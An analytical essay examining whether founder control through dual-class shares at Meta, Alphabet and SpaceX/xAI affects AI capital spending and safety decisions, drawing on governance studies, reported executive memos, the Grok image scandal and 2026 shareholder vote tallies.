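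The study's test of capital spending is the most relevant to data centres. It covered 427 companies in years when their capital spending rose by at least 5%, and measured how much the share price gained, relative to the industry, for each extra dollar spent. When the ratio of votes to ownership was one standard deviation higher, an extra dollar of capital spending added 27 cents less to shareholders' wealth. Companies with higher ratios also paid their chief executives more and made worse acquisitions.

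Using the coefficients in the study, an extra dollar of capex was worth:

$0.957 − $0.190 × (share of votes ÷ share of ownership)

That comes to 77 cents when votes match ownership and 54 cents at a ratio of 2.2, about the average in their main sample. At Zuckerberg's ratio of 4.5 (60.6 ÷ 13.4), it comes to 10 cents. The 10 cents is a warning rather than an estimate for Meta's data centres, because three-quarters of the observations in the main sample had ratios below 2.4. Masulis and colleagues also thought technology companies were less likely to overinvest. They got similar results when they repeated the test without those companies, so the finding does not depend on firms like Meta and may not apply to them.

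A more basic problem is that the measure judges spending by the share price in the same year, while Goshen and Hamdani argue that investors may misjudge a founder's plan at first. The measure would therefore count a good investment as waste if investors initially disliked it. The researchers also could not rule out that some unmeasured trait of the companies caused both the unequal voting rights and the poor spending.

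Studies that cover longer periods account better for misjudgement, because they give a plan time to succeed. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) examined 8,277 companies that went public between 1980 and 2019, including 695 with dual-class shares. It matched 563 of the dual-class companies with single-class companies of similar size, industry, profitability and listing date, then compared their Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets.

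At the end of their listing year, the dual-class companies had an average Q of 3.20, a 14% premium over the 2.81 of their matches. The premium faded and had become a discount seven to nine years after listing. The initial premium was concentrated in companies whose founders still managed them and were 49 or younger at the listing. The researchers caution that the dual-class structure may not have caused the premium, because companies with unusually high valuations may find it easier to sell shares with weak votes.

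Zuckerberg was 28 when Facebook, now Meta, listed in 2012, so he belonged to the group with the largest initial premium. By 2026 Meta had been public for 14 years and Google for 22, both well past the age at which the average advantage had disappeared. SpaceX listed only in June 2026, but Musk was by then in his mid-fifties. The premium and its decline are averages over hundreds of companies, most of them far smaller, and both Meta and Google have made their long-term shareholders rich.

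Kim and Michaely (2018) found the same decline in value in data from 1971 to 2015. They also found that mature dual-class companies fell behind in profit margins, labour productivity and innovative output. These measures don't depend on investors' opinions, so defenders of founder control can't dismiss them as easily.

These studies are relevant to whether a founder will waste money on AI, but none of them measures safety. In all of them, a delay that lowered Meta's profits would look like a bad decision even if it protected the public.

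### Spending and safety with and without a controlling founder

Customers' orders and rivals' budgets explain how much these companies spend on AI better than voting rights do. Amazon is spending more of its cash than Meta, which we would not expect if founder control were the main cause of heavy AI spending. In the year to September 2026, Amazon's net spending on property and equipment was $1.25 for every dollar of cash its operations produced. In the summer quarter, Alphabet spent $1.22 and Meta $1.06. Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder, still had cash left over.

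Founder control seems to matter more for projects that have no customers yet. Meta's Reality Labs division lost about $77 billion between 2021 and 2025. A salaried chief executive would probably have lost the job over that, though companies without dual-class shares also tolerate long losses. Amazon's devices business, which makes Alexa speakers, lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, was chief executive for most of that period and had great influence without a majority of the votes.

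*Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) explains that kind of influence. Investors and directors may believe that a famous chief executive is irreplaceable, so they give way even when they have the votes to refuse. Tesla, which Musk also runs, has one vote per share, yet in November 2025 more than 75% of the votes cast favoured a pay package for him worth up to about $1 trillion. Comparing companies only by their voting rules therefore exaggerates the difference between them.

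Managers without founder control have also chosen speed over caution. The *New York Times* reported in April 2023 that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, had told colleagues it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about problems they could fix later. Microsoft had just released its Bing chatbot. In March 2023 it eliminated its ethics and society team but kept a separate office for responsible AI. Amazon took longer to publish its safety report on Nova Premier than xAI did for Grok 4.

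As written, Microsoft's promise to pause if it can't control a risk is stronger than Meta's or Google's. But Microsoft and Amazon also sell other developers' models, so they give up less by pausing. Comparing these two companies with only three others can't separate the effect of selling those models from the effect of dispersed ownership.

Founder control most clearly changes who intervenes. Reporters have personally linked founders at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX's xAI to decisions about what a model should refuse or when a product should launch. Zuckerberg's part in Meta's chatbot rules and the launch of Muse is already familiar. Brin and Musk are two more cases, and they had very different amounts of power over the outcome.

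### Brin's memo on filters

Brin left day-to-day work at Google in 2019. By 2023 he was back at the office three or four days a week and was reportedly involved in some hiring, according to Fortune (2025). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called his return "fantastic" and credited it with helping secure the resources needed to train frontier models, according to Fortune (2026).

In a February 2025 memo to the staff working on Gemini, Brin recommended being in the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity", *Fortune* reported. *The Verge* described a further passage, which PYMNTS relayed in *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks*. Brin wrote that the "final race to AGI" (AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks) "is afoot". He complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters", told staff to stop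 "building nanny products", and asked them to trust users more.

A year earlier, Brin had put more weight on testing. Google had paused Gemini's image feature after it generated historically false pictures, including racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Brin said that Google had "definitely messed up", mostly because it had not tested thoroughly, according to Fortune (2024).

The two positions are compatible, since someone could reasonably want both fewer refusals and more testing. Google had tuned the image generator to show diverse people, and more testing would have revealed that the tuning went too far. Refusing to answer a harmless medical question also makes the product worse. The rest of the memo creates the conflict, because staff who believe they are in a final race have less time to find out which filters are useless and which prevent harm.

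Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about a month later without a safety report. That spring it also disclosed that another new model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had scored worse than its predecessor on two automated safety tests, by 4.1% on text prompts and 9.6% on image prompts. TechCrunch reported that Google blamed part of the decline on false alarms. These events are consistent with Google following Brin's advice, but OpenAI and Meta were also making their models refuse less at the time, and no public document connects the memo to either release.

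Brin also could not impose his view alone. He is a director of Alphabet, not its chief executive, and he needs Larry Page's votes to control the company. Together, the founders held 52.9% of the votes at the 2026 annual meeting, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). But Google's managers know that the two men could replace them, so a memo from Brin has more influence than one from an ordinary colleague.

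### Musk and Grok's image generator

From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or lingerie, often in sexual poses. Grok produced tens of thousands of sexualised images of women and girls without their consent, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

A person with knowledge of xAI told CNN that Musk had pushed back internally against guardrails for Grok. Several members of xAI's safety team, already small compared with its competitors' teams, had left in the weeks before the scandal. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI in Crisis as More People Speak Out* quotes an insider who said Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions on explicit content. That insider may well be CNN's source, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

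Other evidence comes from former employees. One told *The Verge* that Musk had pushed for a less restricted model and regarded safety measures as censorship, and that xAI had "zero safety whatsoever", according to The Decoder. A second complained about the company's focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards. Unhappy former employees may exaggerate, and no published email shows Musk rejecting a particular safeguard. Still, the accounts are consistent with each other and with his years of public criticism of "woke" AI. They are fairly good evidence of his attitude, but weaker evidence that he knew what Grok would do.

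Musk said in January that he was not aware of Grok producing any naked images of minors. He and xAI said they removed illegal material and suspended the accounts responsible.

Commercial pressure contributed too. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* connects the images with Musk's drive to make Grok more popular. Grok was well behind ChatGPT, and offering a feature that other companies refused to offer was one way to attract attention. A manager with no controlling stake could have felt the same temptation, but would have been less likely to keep the feature running for days while governments on several continents complained, because a board could have overruled him.

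Most of the visible resistance came from regulators. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. X restricted image generation to paying users and later said it would block such edits where they were illegal. After that announcement, The Post found that people in the United States could still make the images in the separate Grok app. The restrictions seem to have gone little further than the law required.

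xAI was a private company at the time, so ordinary investors had no vote. SpaceX's later purchase of xAI and its stock market listing did not give the new shareholders control over Grok either. Before the merger, regulatory filings put Musk's holding at about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes. The shares issued for xAI and in the listing will have changed both percentages, though he remains the controlling shareholder. On the older figures, his ratio of votes to ownership was about 1.9, much lower than Zuckerberg's. He therefore bears far more of the cost when SpaceX loses value, which should discourage waste, but it did not prevent the Grok scandal.

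Musk's record also makes it hard to predict how a founder will use control. In March 2023 he incorporated xAI and, later that month, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

### Whether investors can still make a founder change course

Meta's share price fell by almost three-quarters between the start of 2022 and early November that year. Its advertising revenue had begun to shrink, partly because Apple had made it harder to track iPhone users, while its spending on data centres and virtual reality kept rising. Zuckerberg held a majority of the shareholder votes throughout, so the period is a good test of whether control protects a founder from pressure from investors.

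On 24 October 2022, Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, an investment firm that owned Meta shares, published a letter asking Meta to make three cuts. Two days later Meta forecast even higher capital spending for 2023, and its shares fell 25% the next day. Within two weeks it announced that it would cut 11,000 jobs, and in March 2023 it announced 10,000 more job cuts.

| What Altimeter asked for | What Meta did |
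|---|---|
| Cut staff costs by at least 20% | Its workforce fell 23% between September 2022 and December 2023 |
| Cut capex to $25 billion a year | Capex fell from $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023 |
| Limit spending on the metaverse to $5 billion a year | Reality Labs' loss grew from $13.7 billion in 2022 to $16.1 billion in 2023 |

Zuckerberg gave investors most of what they wanted on staff cuts, roughly half of what they wanted on capex, and nothing on virtual reality, the project he cared about most. He could choose where to cut, but he could not ignore the share price, because Meta pays much of its staff in shares and most of his own wealth is in the company.

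That choice matters for safety. In September 2022, after its shares had fallen by more than half, Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, a group of about two dozen people who looked for harms that new products might cause. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that most of them would move to other work at Meta. The timing doesn't prove the share price was the reason, but small teams with no product of their own are easy to cut when money is short.

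The episode also provides one of the better arguments for founder control. In 2022 Meta needed graphics chips to recommend short videos. Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel in an April 2024 interview that he had ordered twice as many as Meta needed for that purpose, because he didn't want to be caught short again by something he couldn't yet foresee. Meta later used the spare chips to train its Llama models. This is Zuckerberg's own account, given after the decision had proved successful. Still, it is the kind of decision Goshen and Hamdani have in mind, since investors at the time were demanding less spending on that equipment.

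A company with dispersed ownership might have changed its leader as well as its budget. In 2013, a week after Steve Ballmer announced that he would retire as Microsoft's chief executive, the investment firm ValueAct obtained the right to a seat on the company's board while owning less than 1% of it. Altimeter was dealing with a founder who controlled the company, so it could only write letters.

Since then, Meta has kept increasing its capital spending despite much smaller falls in its share price, so it may take a fall close to the 2022 collapse for investors to make Zuckerberg cut back. Meta's wish to sell new shares may give investors some influence, but those who push for higher profits are not necessarily pushing for safer models.

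### What the other shareholders vote for

Meta's annual meeting on 27 May 2026 offers a direct, if crude, way to compare Zuckerberg's wishes with everyone else's. *Meta AGM Results*, an issue of a corporate governance newsletter, recalculated the votes without him. For each shareholder proposal, it subtracted his 3,418,879,127 votes from those against and then divided the votes in favour by the total that remained. On one vote per share, the calculation is:

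- Votes for: 1.313 billion.
- Votes against: 3.648 billion − 3.419 billion = 0.229 billion.
- Support: 1.313 ÷ (1.313 + 0.229) = 85.2%.

The count is unofficial, and Meta doesn't publish results by class of share. But the assumption that Zuckerberg opposed every proposal is safe if he cast all 3.4 billion of his votes the same way. According to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), no shareholder proposal received even 1.4 billion votes in favour, and abstentions never reached 35 million.

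The percentages leave out shareholders who didn't vote. The last column below includes them, using the turnout that Meta reported.

| Proposal | Official support | Without Zuckerberg | Share of all votes he didn't hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% | 60% |
| Publish results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% | 45% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% | 23% |
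| Data-protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% | 15% |
| Report on tying executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% | 8% |

Most other shareholders want equal votes, but far fewer support the three proposals closest to AI and safety. The child-safety proposal received only one vote in nine, even though juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico had found against Meta two months earlier.

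Alphabet's results look similar. According to Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, a proposal for one vote per share received 31.2% support, and a proposal for a report on the risks of using outside data in AI received 12.3%. A proposal to make the board's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI received 3.7%. If Page and Brin voted against all three and every other shareholder voted, support among other shareholders was about 66%, 26% and 8%, respectively. Lower turnout would raise these figures somewhat.

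Amazon has no founder with a majority of the votes, so its results show other shareholders' views more directly. Its most popular AI proposal, on how data centres and AI would affect the company's climate targets, won 18.4% of the vote. A proposal for an AI advisory council focused on workers won 0.001%. Across Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, average official support for AI proposals fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, although the proposals changed from year to year.

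In theory, large investment funds should care more than founders about damage outside the company. An index fund that owns Meta also owns many of the banks, hospitals and retailers that a dangerous model could harm, while Zuckerberg's wealth is mostly in Meta. The votes show little sign of such concern. Funds may doubt that another report would make anyone safer, or distrust the groups behind the proposals, such as the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative campaign group that submitted the data proposal. Glass Lewis's explanation is that investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy.

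None of the AI proposals that Glass Lewis describes would have made a company test its models for longer or hold back a dangerous one, so the results can't be used to predict how shareholders would vote on such a requirement. Still, it would be unwise to assume that safety would improve if Zuckerberg lost his majority, because the shareholders who would gain his power have asked for little.

Even with equal votes, shareholders might not remove Zuckerberg. Excluding his own votes, he had 79.4% support as a director. Another director, John Elkann, who attended fewer than three-quarters of his board and committee meetings in 2025, had only 44.6%. Elkann would have kept his seat even with that result, because Meta had twelve nominees for twelve seats and shareholders could only vote for a nominee or withhold their votes. With equal votes, shareholders could nominate a rival with a real chance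 of winning, so the board would probably change before the chief executive did. A more independent board could ask harder questions about an early launch or a costly delay.

Shareholders rarely vote on products at any company, but at Amazon or Microsoft they can replace directors after a reckless launch. That prospect may make a chief executive more careful, or more hurried if shareholders seem likely to punish falling behind. At Meta, shareholders other than Zuckerberg cannot replace directors for either reason. He held Muse back in April and released it in September, and their votes could not have reversed either decision.
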